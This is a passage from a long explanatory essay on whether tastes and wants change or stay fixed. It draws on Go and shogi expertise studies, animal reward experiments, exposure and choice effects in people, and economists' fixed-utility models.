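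RIKEN's *Revealing how experts' minds tick* (2011) reports that professional shogi players showed especially strong activity in the precuneus when they looked at positions typical of real games. The precuneus is an area towards the back of the brain that helps process spatial relationships. When the professionals had to choose a move quickly, but not when they had time to search, they also showed activity in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in habits. According to RIKEN, amateurs used only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes in Scientific American's *Intuition May Reveal Where Expertise Resides in the Brain* that the caudate responded less reliably and less strongly in amateurs.

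Professionals might already have had unusual brains, so the team trained beginners for a second study, published in 2012. Nineteen people who had never played shogi practised a small version on a five-by-five board for 15 weeks, for about 40 minutes a day on average. The researchers scanned them in weeks 2–3 and again in weeks 14–15. Activity in the front of the caudate grew as the players got better at finding moves quickly, while activity in the cortex was already present at the first scan and stayed the same. Koch reports that the players who improved most had the strongest caudate signal at the end.

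The two studies make it plausible that practice turns slow analysis into quick judgement. As Koch warns, they don't establish that the caudate produces the judgement, because nobody blocked it to see whether the skill disappeared. When the second study came out, Keiji Tanaka, who led the research, said in Medical Xpress' *Game of Japanese chess reveals how experts develop their capacity* (2013) that the team still wanted to find out what the caudate computes.

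The shogi studies provide almost no evidence about valuing. Players had to find the correct answer to each problem, whether or not they thought it beautiful, and the beginners were playing partly for prize money. Wan and colleagues found, in their 2016 paper, that areas at the front of the brain became active after a player had chosen a move, most of all when he was unsure. But he was apparently still wondering whether the move was right. Someone could learn to spot checkmates quickly in 15 weeks and still not want to play shogi again.

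### What the programs changed

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. Its most famous move, move 37 of the second game, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Professionals considered shoulder hits on the fifth line bad because they left the opponent too much territory. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), the estimated probability that a human professional would play move 37 was about one in ten thousand. An insider quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recalls that some players thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake. Within months, professionals were experimenting with early moves on the fifth line.

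Another change, the early 3-3 invasion, affected ordinary play more deeply. The 3-3 point is where the third lines from a corner's two edges cross. Invading there early was a poor exchange in traditional theory, because the invader gets a small territory while the opponent gets influence over the rest of the board. A writer for the American Go Association recalled that a year earlier, a strong player would have laughed at a weaker player who tried it, and a teacher would have screamed. Now Ke Jie, whom many considered the best player in the world, was doing it as early as the third move.

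Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the effect on professional play as a whole. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they used KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, to find the move it would have played and calculate how much the human's choice reduced the chance of winning. A move as good as KataGo's scored 100, and one that reduced the chance of winning by five percentage points scored 95.

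For 66 years the average hardly moved, and then, after 2016 and 2017, it rose sharply. The researchers also marked the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the collection. Here is what their regression implies, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game:

| Type of move | Improvement after the programs arrived |
|---|---|
| Moves that did not break with precedent | about 0.60 points |
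| The move that first broke with precedent | about 1.11 points |

These gains are small for a single move, but each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so they add up. Before the programs, the move that broke with precedent was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves, but afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse. Players also began to break with precedent earlier in the game.

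Players could have done all this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory wouldn't help. They found it in the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. This suggests that players had acquired a new sense of what a good move looks like, which they could apply to unfamiliar positions. However, Shin and colleagues compared periods, and they don't claim to have shown that novelty caused the better play.

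A player who cared only about winning would have changed in the same way, because the programs changed everyone's expectations about which moves work. The result therefore shows that the trained eye "updates with experience", as the commenter put it, but not that what players love has changed too.

### Did the ugly moves come to look good?

Professionals' ratings of the beauty of particular moves, from before and after 2016, would help answer this question directly, but the available evidence is mostly what players do and what they say in interviews. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), says that moves once considered common sense have vanished from play, while techniques that didn't exist before have become popular. This is a change in what players accept. Lee Sedol's reaction in 2016, quoted by Shin and colleagues, was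 closer to doubt than to a new liking. He wondered whether the moves he had known were the right ones, and said that AlphaGo's style was so unusual that he needed time to adjust.

Advice from Lee Chang-ho, an earlier Korean champion, hints at how adjustment might become appreciation. He thinks players should work out why a program chose its moves and make them their own, rather than just follow them, the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reports. A player who has done that may see purpose in a move that used to seem clumsy. The move would probably look less ugly to her, but this is an inference, and a player can understand a move perfectly well and still dislike it.

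Evidence that something was lost is easier to find. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day by reproducing a program's moves instead of developing their own style. It reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the programs' choices more than 37% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of the moves in their collection, mostly from games played before 2016, matched KataGo's choice. The two counts may cover different stages of the game, but strong players evidently chose the same moves as these programs quite often before the programs existed.

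Lee Sedol told an audience in Seoul in March 2026 that every move in the history of Go had contained a player's personality and emotions, and that AI has neither. He added that the human game can continue, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*. If players had valued the elegance of their old style only as a sign that it would win, they would have had no reason to miss it once that sign proved unreliable. But Lee describes self-expression, which isn't quite the same as a beautiful arrangement of stones.

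A survey of chess players in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points in the same direction. Of the respondents, 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike, and 70% said that style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess completely. The second result suggests that people value style for itself only while players can still disagree about what wins. In the last section's terms, uncertainty would be a condition for valuing style but not the purpose of valuing it.

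Some players report no loss. In Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*, one player admits that during training games he sometimes feels an urge to check what the program would do instead of doing the hard work himself. He resists by remembering why he plays, and he says superhuman programs have not changed his reasons.

### Beauty and success in science

The philosopher James McAllister has argued that scientists' taste in theories develops in much the same way. In *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*, McAllister (1989) holds that scientists base their standards of beauty on past theories, so the standards lag behind progress towards the truth. He later called this process the aesthetic induction. According to a review of his book from SHiPS, a science education site, a scientific community weights each aesthetic property in proportion to the success of the current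 theories that have it.

Astronomers, for example, once found Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits ugly compared with Copernicus's circles, and ellipses really are more complicated. Now that Kepler's theory has succeeded, people tend to find ellipses at least as beautiful. McAllister makes a similar point about the Eiffel Tower, whose iron frame defied the taste of its day. The look of iron gained wide appeal as people discovered how useful the material was.

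Theo Kuipers (2002), in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, divides the aesthetic induction into two processes. When successful theories keep sharing some feature, scientists come to *like* the feature and to *expect* it in the next successful theory. Scientists who dislike a feature at first can become indifferent to it and then come to like it. The same distinction comes up repeatedly in the Go evidence. The growing expectation is a change of belief, which the fixed-utility model allows, but the growing liking looks like a change of value. The two could also change at different speeds. For example, Mina might accept within a week that the early invasion works but still wince when she plays it a year later.

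Kuipers then asks when such a liking would be a good guide to the truth. He treats a theory as the set of possibilities it allows. For example, there might be five conceivable orbits, *a* to *e*, of which nature permits only *a*, *b* and *c*. One theory allows *a*, *b*, *d* and *e*, and its rival allows *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The rival is closer to the truth because it keeps every real possibility the first theory allows, adds *c*, and drops the impossible *e*. If every orbit except *e* is symmetrical, then all the real orbits and all those the rival allows are symmetrical, but the first theory allows an asymmetrical one. A scientist who preferred the rival for its symmetry would therefore choose the theory closer to the truth.

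Her taste helped only because the real orbits happen to be symmetrical, and she can't look that up. Kuipers therefore concludes that beauty can point towards truth, but scientists should trust it less than successful predictions.

Critics have found cases that fit the induction badly. People preferred simple theories in ancient Greece, and scientists still do, but if taste follows the record of past theories, that preference should have risen and fallen as simple theories did better or worse. Kuipers thinks scientists often choose their concepts and subject matter so that the resulting laws come out simple. That would keep simple theories successful and so partly answer the objection, though it also suggests that the taste for simplicity helps produce the record that supposedly explains it. In Go, we should likewise expect players' dislike of the empty triangle to last longer than their dislike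 of early invasions, because the triangle has one liberty fewer than a straight line whatever any program plays.

A more general difficulty is that familiarity, rather than success, may be what changes players' taste. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Aesthetics in Science* explains that McAllister's argument relies on the finding that people often come to like things merely through repeated exposure. Scientists see successful theories most often, and after 2016 Go players often saw the programs' best moves. If players came to like the early invasion, it may be because it wins or just because they kept seeing it. We could separate these causes by looking at moves that are common but weak, or strong but rare.

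### How far the example carries

A player's goal of winning stays fixed while her taste changes, so a defender of the fixed-utility model could cite Go as a supporting example. On this view, Mina's only goal is to win, and her sense of elegance is a forecast of which moves will help her do so. This account fits the game better than it fits players' motives. Mina aims to win when she plays, but she may spend her evenings at Go partly for the beauty of the stones, and the regrets of professionals suggest that some of them cared about more than the result.

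Even in Go, the check is inexact, because a program's estimate of a position isn't the chance that a particular human will win from it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated chance of winning the first game briefly passed 99% before he made a serious mistake and lost. For Mina, a slightly inferior move may be the better choice if it leaves a position she can read, so her liking for clear shapes could be helping her win even when KataGo rates those moves lower.

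Outside games, it is often unclear how to check whether a taste is good. Scientists can compare a theory with observations, though this may take decades. Daniel can measure his blood pressure, but to judge whether a morning on the hill was well spent, he has to rely partly on tastes he acquired there. Without a reliable check, people may also abandon something good. Shin and colleagues noticed that professionals' first ten moves seemed to improve slightly in the 1980s and then get worse again. They suggest that players may have discovered better openings and dropped them because nobody could fully recognize how good they were. If that can happen to professionals who find out several times a month whether they have won, we should expect it to happen much more often to people choosing hobbies or friends.

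## What do experiments show about how wants change?

Unlike a Go player's taste, most wants don't come with a score, so psychologists have tried changing them on purpose to see what it takes. Someone may start drinking more water because they read that it is healthy (a change of belief), because they are thirsty (a change of bodily state), or because they have come to like water more (a change of value). Experimenters can sometimes tell these apart by controlling what a subject could have learned. This is easiest with laboratory rats, because the experimenter knows nearly everything they have tasted.

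### Rats that don't know what food is worth

In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made some of them hungry and measured how much they pressed when the lever no longer delivered food, so they had to rely on what they already knew. *Animal emotion*, a paper on how to define emotion in other species, reports that the hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already eaten one of the foods while hungry did adjust their pressing to its new value.

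*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had first drunk some while thirsty. Similarly, rats that learned to press for food when hungry don't slow down once they are full until they have eaten that food on a full stomach. Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson called this incentive learning.

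*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* compared eight mice that had gone 16 hours without food with seven that had gone only two. Both groups were about equally quick to take their first lick of sugar solution, but the less hungry mice then licked less, in fewer and shorter bursts.

Even the link between hunger and food is partly learned. Burton and Balleine cite a study in which young rats going hungry for the first time ate too little to meet their needs, though they soon learned to eat more. In another, hungry rat pups didn't look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before.

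Incentive learning can naturally be described as a change of belief. Balleine's rats knew that the lever produced pellets, but they didn't know how good pellets were when they were hungry. *On the origin of the reward function* takes this view, describing the research as showing that animals learn in which states an outcome is desirable. The change could also be described as one of values, with the rats giving the pellets a new value once they had eaten them hungry, and we can't tell from lever presses alone which description is right. In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Rescorla also reported experiments that cast doubt on whether tasting is always necessary.

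### Rats that want salt before they have tasted it

Robinson and Berridge (2013) got a very different result with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*. They gave 12 rats a solution about three times as salty as seawater, delivering it straight into their mouths through a tube because rats usually refuse to drink anything so salty. Before each dose, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The liquid came whether or not the rats touched the levers. The rats soon began to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

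After at least 50 pairings of the lever with salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever slid out, but no salt followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared and began sniffing and gnawing it within seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active.

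Later that day the rats were given the solution itself, and they showed 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as sticking out their tongues, as on any previous day. Tasting it didn't make the already attractive lever more attractive. Five days later, when the rats' sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever no longer attracted them and repelled them again, though less than before, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

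Twelve rats is a small sample, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive. But the effect was large, and it fits other findings. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats sought out a bitter or sour flavour that had once come mixed with salt, even though they had never tasted salt while deprived. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine neurons, brain cells closely involved in motivation, as rats tasted salty water. The cells' activity normally dropped below its resting level, but in sodium-depleted rats it rose higher than it had for sugar.

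Balleine's rats needed to taste food in a new bodily state before they would work for it, while Robinson and Berridge's rats pursued a signal for salt at once, probably because the two experiments measured different kinds of want. Balleine's rats used the lever to get food, whereas for Robinson and Berridge's rats the lever was a signal, like the smell of a bakery. Burton and Balleine argue that signals are directly connected to bodily needs, so their attraction changes as soon as the need does. The value of something an animal works for depends on how the animal felt when it last consumed it.

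Robinson and Berridge make a similar distinction, noting that in earlier studies, salt-deprived rats failed to take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. The distinction isn't always clear, though. In one older experiment, sodium-deprived rats did press more on a lever that had been paired with salt, perhaps because the lever was both a means of getting salt and a signal for it.

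The salt experiment changed the rats' bodily state without teaching them anything new about the lever, which still meant salt. Their new want wasn't an updating value either, because it didn't come from experience and it faded when their sodium levels recovered. A defender of the fixed-utility model can say that one utility function covers all bodily states. The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that a want can only be the sum of past satisfactions, since these rats had never enjoyed strong salt.

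### Wanting and liking

The rats gnawed the lever even though they got no salt from it. Kent Berridge has argued for decades that feeling pulled toward something is separate from getting pleasure from it. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into "liking", the pleasure something gives; "wanting", the pull that it or a reminder of it exerts; and learning what predicts what. The quotation marks around "wanting" show that the word has a narrow sense here. When Joan wants to go for a walk because she thinks it would do her good, she may feel no such pull.

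Researchers measure "liking" in rats by their reactions to taste. Sweet tastes make them stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while nasty ones make them gape. The unpublished philosophy paper *Liking versus Wanting* summarizes experiments that separated these reactions from appetite. Stimulating one part of the brain made animals show more pleasure in their food without eating more of it. Stimulating another part made them eat more and work harder for food without showing more pleasure. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded from a review and a new study of dopamine-depleted animals that dopamine supports wanting a reward, but not liking it or learning about it.

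Some evidence points to the same split in people. Decades ago, researchers gave a few patients a button that sent a current into their own brains, and the patients pressed it almost continually. According to *Liking versus Wanting*, they showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly reported an urge to press again, although observers took their behavior for intense pleasure. In a more ordinary example from the paper, its author plays solitaire as a break from writing, decides that this game will be the last, and then starts another, bored and expecting no fun from it.

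If someone pursues a thing more than before, that doesn't show that she values it more. Allport's list of independent motives had the same problem. In the salt experiment, however, "liking" seems to have changed along with "wanting", because more than 80% of the rats made the pleased face at the lever before they got any salt.

The split also clarifies what Balleine's rats were missing. On Burton and Balleine's account, it was the emotional response an animal has while consuming a goal, which changes the goal's value. If they are right, feelings help to set goals, even in rats. This supports the commenter's emphasis on felt value, though a feeling could change a goal's value by informing the animal about something it already valued.

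### A taste for hidden caffeine

People can tell experimenters what they like, but they are often wrong about why. *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?*, a paper about a questionnaire on people's motives, summarizes experiments by teams led by Peter Rogers and Martin Yeomans, in which people tried an unfamiliar drink several times. They grew to like the drink more if it contained caffeine and they were in caffeine withdrawal. The proposed explanation is that they came to associate the flavour with relief.

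A randomised trial, *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, tested a lemon drink in people's everyday lives. Trained tasters couldn't distinguish the version with caffeine from the version without. But people who got the caffeine liked their drink more and drank more of it. Only 51% of them guessed that it contained caffeine, about the rate expected by chance.

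This is a better candidate for a change of value than anything in the rat experiments. Most of the drinkers had no good idea of what was in the drink, so they can't have reasoned that it would cure their headache. They just found that they liked lemon. In the questionnaire study, taste was an important motive for every type of caffeine drinker, and someone in the trial would probably have given the same reason. Like Mill's misers, the drinkers had come to like something for itself because of what it had brought them, though they didn't know what that was.

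Associations can also make people like things less. In *Taste matters*, a very small study, ten people saw coloured shapes that signalled whether a sweet alcoholic solution was about to enter their mouths. They liked the shape that signalled alcohol less afterwards, and the next day they still preferred the shape that had signalled no alcohol. One of the ten showed the opposite pattern.

### Familiarity and quality

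Wants may change without a reward. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed students invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, some as many as 25 times. The students gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. It occurs even when people don't know they have seen something before. In a 1980 experiment, William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes for a thousandth of a second. Viewers couldn't later tell these shapes from new ones, but they preferred the shapes they had been shown about 60% of the time.

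If repeated exposure shapes taste in general, a person's love of the outdoors may show only that she has spent a lot of time there. In a 2003 study, the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed Impressionist paintings to his students during a course, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often as the famous ones. By the end, the students chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students who hadn't seen them. Cutting argued that exposure explains a good deal about which paintings people come to regard as great.

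In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues objected that Cutting had shown his students only good paintings. They repeated the experiment with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose paintings of glowing cottages critics have called a crime against aesthetics. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw paintings during seven weeks of classes and then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale. They liked Kinkade's paintings less the more often they had seen them.

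The Tennessee press release reports no significant change in how much students liked Millais's paintings, but the University of Leeds' release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that students liked them more. The drop in liking for Kinkade's paintings is therefore the safer finding, and it is enough to show that exposure doesn't always increase liking. Meskin and colleagues think the students gradually noticed what was wrong with Kinkade's paintings.

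The Go evidence lacked this kind of test, which involves something common but, at least in the critics' view, poor. If the explanation is right, the students were responding to quality as well as familiarity. But boredom could also explain the result. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a theory that people first come to like a thing as they learn that it is harmless, then tire of it, and tire of simple things sooner. If Kinkade's paintings are simpler than Millais's, the students may just have tired of them sooner.

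Such studies also risk circularity. For a follow-up, Meskin and colleagues considered using work by Armen Eloyan, another supposedly bad painter, but dropped the idea when they began to like his paintings. If researchers stop counting art as bad once they come to like it, their studies will find that people don't come to like bad art.

The philosopher Bence Nanay raises a different problem for both sides in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*. He points out that Cutting and Meskin tested people on the same paintings they had already seen. Coming to prefer one Sisley landscape doesn't show whether someone will like a new one. To change a person's taste, exposure would have to affect how she responds to other paintings of the same kind. Most of Cutting's students also rated the paintings in under a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim liked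 to spend about two hours with a painting before judging it.

*Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* comes closer to testing taste in Nanay's sense. In three of its studies, people practised reflecting on paintings of a kind they didn't particularly like. Afterwards they liked that kind of art more, looked at it for longer, and were keener to see other examples. Exposure alone didn't seem to explain this, and they liked their favourite kind of art as much as before. Similarly, in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like difficult portraits after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely becoming familiar with them. Viewers who knew more about art came to like them through familiarity alone, perhaps because they were already thinking about what they saw.

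Recent work suggests that mere exposure doesn't explain why people like art. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, found that showing people abstract paintings repeatedly didn't make them like the paintings more, and that three showings made the paintings less moving. People were more moved by paintings that reminded them of something in their own lives. Mere exposure may still explain why someone prefers one meaningless shape to another, but with art, how people direct their attention seems to matter more than how often they look.

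### Liking what you have chosen

Choosing may also change what people want. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, and then let each woman choose one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation, known as cognitive dissonance, was that people are uncomfortable about having turned down something good, so they persuade themselves that it wasn't so good. Hundreds of experiments on dissonance followed, many with the same steps of rating, choosing and rating again.

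In 2010 M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this method finds a change even when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose Mina's liking for one film stays at 7 out of 10 and her liking for another stays at 5. Her ratings vary a little, and on Monday she happens to give both films a 6. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose between them.

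| | How much Mina likes it | Monday's rating | Her choice | Friday's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First film | 7 | 6 | Takes it | 7 |
| Second film | 5 | 6 | Rejects it | 5 |

Mina takes the film she really prefers, and on Friday her ratings happen to be accurate. The ratings are now two points further apart, which looks like an effect of the choice. Not everyone's ratings would show this pattern, but on average they would move apart, because a choice reveals something about preferences that the first rating missed.

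Chen and Risen confirmed this by asking some people to rate things twice before choosing. Their ratings still moved towards what they later chose, so the choice can't have caused the change. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers kept publishing studies with the old design despite this flaw.

Better-designed experiments do find an effect. One approach is to run the experiment with the choice either between the two ratings or after both, and count only the extra change when it comes between them. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Michal Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies that avoided the artefact and found a moderate effect. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations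 whose names would flash by too quickly to read. No names were shown, so the choice couldn't reveal any existing preference. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the place they thought they had picked, but not when a computer had picked for them.

It is less clear how long such changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences among smells, describes an early experiment in which people's ratings of jobs had shifted 15 minutes after they chose, but had returned to normal by 90 minutes. But in a 2012 study, Sharot and colleagues still found changed ratings of holiday destinations two and a half to three years after people made hypothetical choices between them. If that result is typical, a choice can create a lasting preference.

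The dissonance explanation is more doubtful than the effect itself. In a study published in 2024 by David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues, 39 laboratories repeated another classic dissonance experiment with almost 4,900 participants. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, and the experimenters reminded some of them that they were free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that these students would feel more discomfort and so change their minds more, but they didn't change their minds more than the others. Both groups did move towards what they had written, compared with students who wrote about something neutral. So acting for a cause may change a person's attitude to it without the process psychologists had assumed.

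Something similar may happen in shops. Peter Riefer, Rosie Prior and colleagues analysed the purchases of more than 280,000 supermarket customers in *Coherency-maximizing exploration in the supermarket* (2017). The longer a customer had been buying the same product, the less likely she was to try an alternative. If shoppers tried alternatives only to gather information, we might expect them to grow more curious as their knowledge went out of date. The researchers suggest that people's preferences shift towards what they have been buying. But a shopper may also keep buying one coffee because she preferred it all along, which is Chen and Risen's problem again, or out of habit.

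Laboratory evidence makes the first explanation more plausible. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* found that after people chose something, they gave more weight to the features that had favoured it and less to the features that had favoured the options they rejected. If Mina buys a coffee because it is cheap, she may come to care more about price.

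### Prices from nowhere

In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard, and then named the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, than those in the bottom half. Yet almost everyone offered more for the better of two wines, so the students ranked the goods sensibly even though the overall level of their prices was arbitrary.

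The students learned nothing about the wine from their social security numbers, but the numbers may not have changed how much they wanted it. They may have had only a vague idea of its worth in dollars and settled on the first figure that seemed acceptable. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tried to rule out ignorance of the product by having people listen to an unpleasant noise before naming the payment they would require to hear it again. An arbitrary starting price still affected their answers.

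Later researchers have had trouble finding such large effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment, the effect was much smaller than in the original. It is still plausible that people partly make up their prices on the spot, but the strong claim, that they have no stable values beneath those prices, needs better evidence.

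### Learning or drift?

The students who tired of Kinkade's paintings and the people who warmed to a holiday they had never really chosen both changed what they liked. The students' change looks like learning, because it seems to depend on something about the paintings. The change in holiday preferences looks like drift, because people would have warmed just as much to any other destination if the experimenter had assigned it instead.

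To test whether people learn what is good or just come to prefer what they choose, researchers could start people with similar needs and circumstances on different paintings or brands of coffee. If people are learning, their preferences should gradually converge. If preferences just follow choices, they should grow further apart, as each person becomes more attached to whatever they picked first. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* includes a simulation in which strong preferences develop this second way, without any feedback about whether the choices were good.

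The hidden caffeine result falls between these two cases. The drinkers came to like the lemon flavour because the drink made them feel better, so their new taste did respond to something real. But the drink helped by relieving withdrawal from earlier caffeine, and the flavour had nothing to do with that. Whether they had learned what was good for them depends on whether we consider the next hour or the next year.

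Introspection won't settle the matter either. Someone who has come to see what is good about a difficult portrait will say she likes it for itself, but so will someone who likes a lemon drink because of the caffeine she can't taste.

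## Can a fixed utility function explain every change of taste?

A defender of the fixed-utility model can accept that people came to like the lemon drink. She can argue that their utility function stayed the same and that, combined with a change in something else about them, it explains what they now choose. The change could be in their skill at enjoying things, what they know about their future tastes, their beliefs about their own values, or which features of an option they attend to.

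### An ear for music

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They concluded that an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, however well hidden.

One of their hardest cases came from the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that what people want is the appreciation they get from music, and that they produce it themselves out of time and skill:

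U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

Here U is the person's utility function, which never changes. M is her appreciation of music, Z is everything else she enjoys, t is the time she spends listening, and S is the skill she has built up, partly through past listening.

Suppose Joan has ten free hours a week and spends t of them on music and z on other things. Let her appreciation of music be M = S × t, where S is her skill as a listener, and let her utility be M + 12√z. The square root means that each extra hour of other things adds less than the one before. In the first year her ear is untrained and S is 2. Listening for an hour a week that year raises S to 3, and listening more than that adds no further skill.

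| | Hours of music | Hours of other things | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, skill 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 × 1 + 12 × 3 = 38 |
| First year, skill 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 × 6 + 12 × 2 = 36 |
| Second year, skill 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 × 1 + 12 × 3 = 39 |
| Second year, skill 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 × 6 + 12 × 2 = 42 |

Joan's best way to divide her ten hours includes one hour of music in the first year and six in the second. We used the same formula in both years, even though a friend would say she had fallen in love with music. Only the time she needs for a unit of appreciation changed, falling from half an hour to twenty minutes. Stigler and Becker call this a fall in the "shadow price" of appreciation.

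The plan is also best if Joan looks ahead, since skipping music in the first year would leave her skill at 2 in the second. If extra hours kept adding skill, she would have a reason to listen more at the start, as an investment. Stigler and Becker expect this incentive to weaken with age, because an older listener has fewer years left to enjoy the return.

Greater skill can also reduce listening. If Joan wanted exactly six units of appreciation a week, she would need three hours in the first year and only two in the second. Stigler and Becker explain heroin use by the reverse process. The user wants euphoria, and each use reduces his capacity for it. If he insists on six units and his capacity falls from 3 units per dose to 2, he goes from two doses to three, though his taste for euphoria hasn't changed.

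Becker and Kevin Murphy used the same device in their 1988 theory of rational addiction, in which users consider how consumption today will affect them later. *Demand* (2011), a handbook chapter on the market for the arts, groups the two theories together and presents "learning by consuming" as another.

### Booking a table months ahead

The skill model assumes that Joan's tastes will be the same next year. Another way to keep the utility function fixed is to accept that her tastes may change and treat her future tastes as something she is unsure about, like the weather.

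Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea with a diner who must choose now which menu she will order from on a night several months away. If Joan already knew that she would want fish, a menu of fish and steak would be exactly as good to her as a menu of fish alone. So if she prefers having both to having either one, she must be unsure which she will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking of menus meets some weak conditions acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes. She values a menu by finding the best dish on it for each taste and adding up the results:

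V(menu) = the sum, over every taste s on the list, of the highest U(dish, s) on the menu

Suppose Joan thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be in the mood for fish. If she is, fish will be worth 10 to her and steak 4. If not, she will be in the mood for steak, and steak will be worth 8 to her and fish 2.

| Menu | Best dish if she favours fish | Best dish if she favours steak | Expected utility |
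|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Steak only | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 8 | 9 |

On this account, when Joan orders steak after eating fish all winter, she has only found out which taste she has, even though her taste seems to have changed. Both were on her list of possible tastes when she booked.

Kreps's theorem doesn't determine which future tastes are on the list. Suppose Joan is choosing among menus made from fish, steak and soup, and prefers longer menus. Her ranking fits a list of three tastes, each with one favourite dish and a tie between the other two. It fits just as well with a list of three other tastes that have no ties. Dekel and colleagues solve this by allowing lotteries on the menu, such as a coin toss between fish and steak. Some lotteries are worth adding to a menu under one list but useless under the other, so Joan's choices about them show which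 list she has. They prove that the list is essentially unique as long as every future taste obeys the expected-utility axioms.

They also drop Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse, so their model can include a diner who prefers a restaurant without puddings because she expects to give in to temptation. They leave open whether the diner has any of these tastes in mind. She may know only that something she can't describe could happen. On this reading, the theorem is about how people behave, so it can apply to Joan even if she never imagined wanting steak.

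### Finding out what one values

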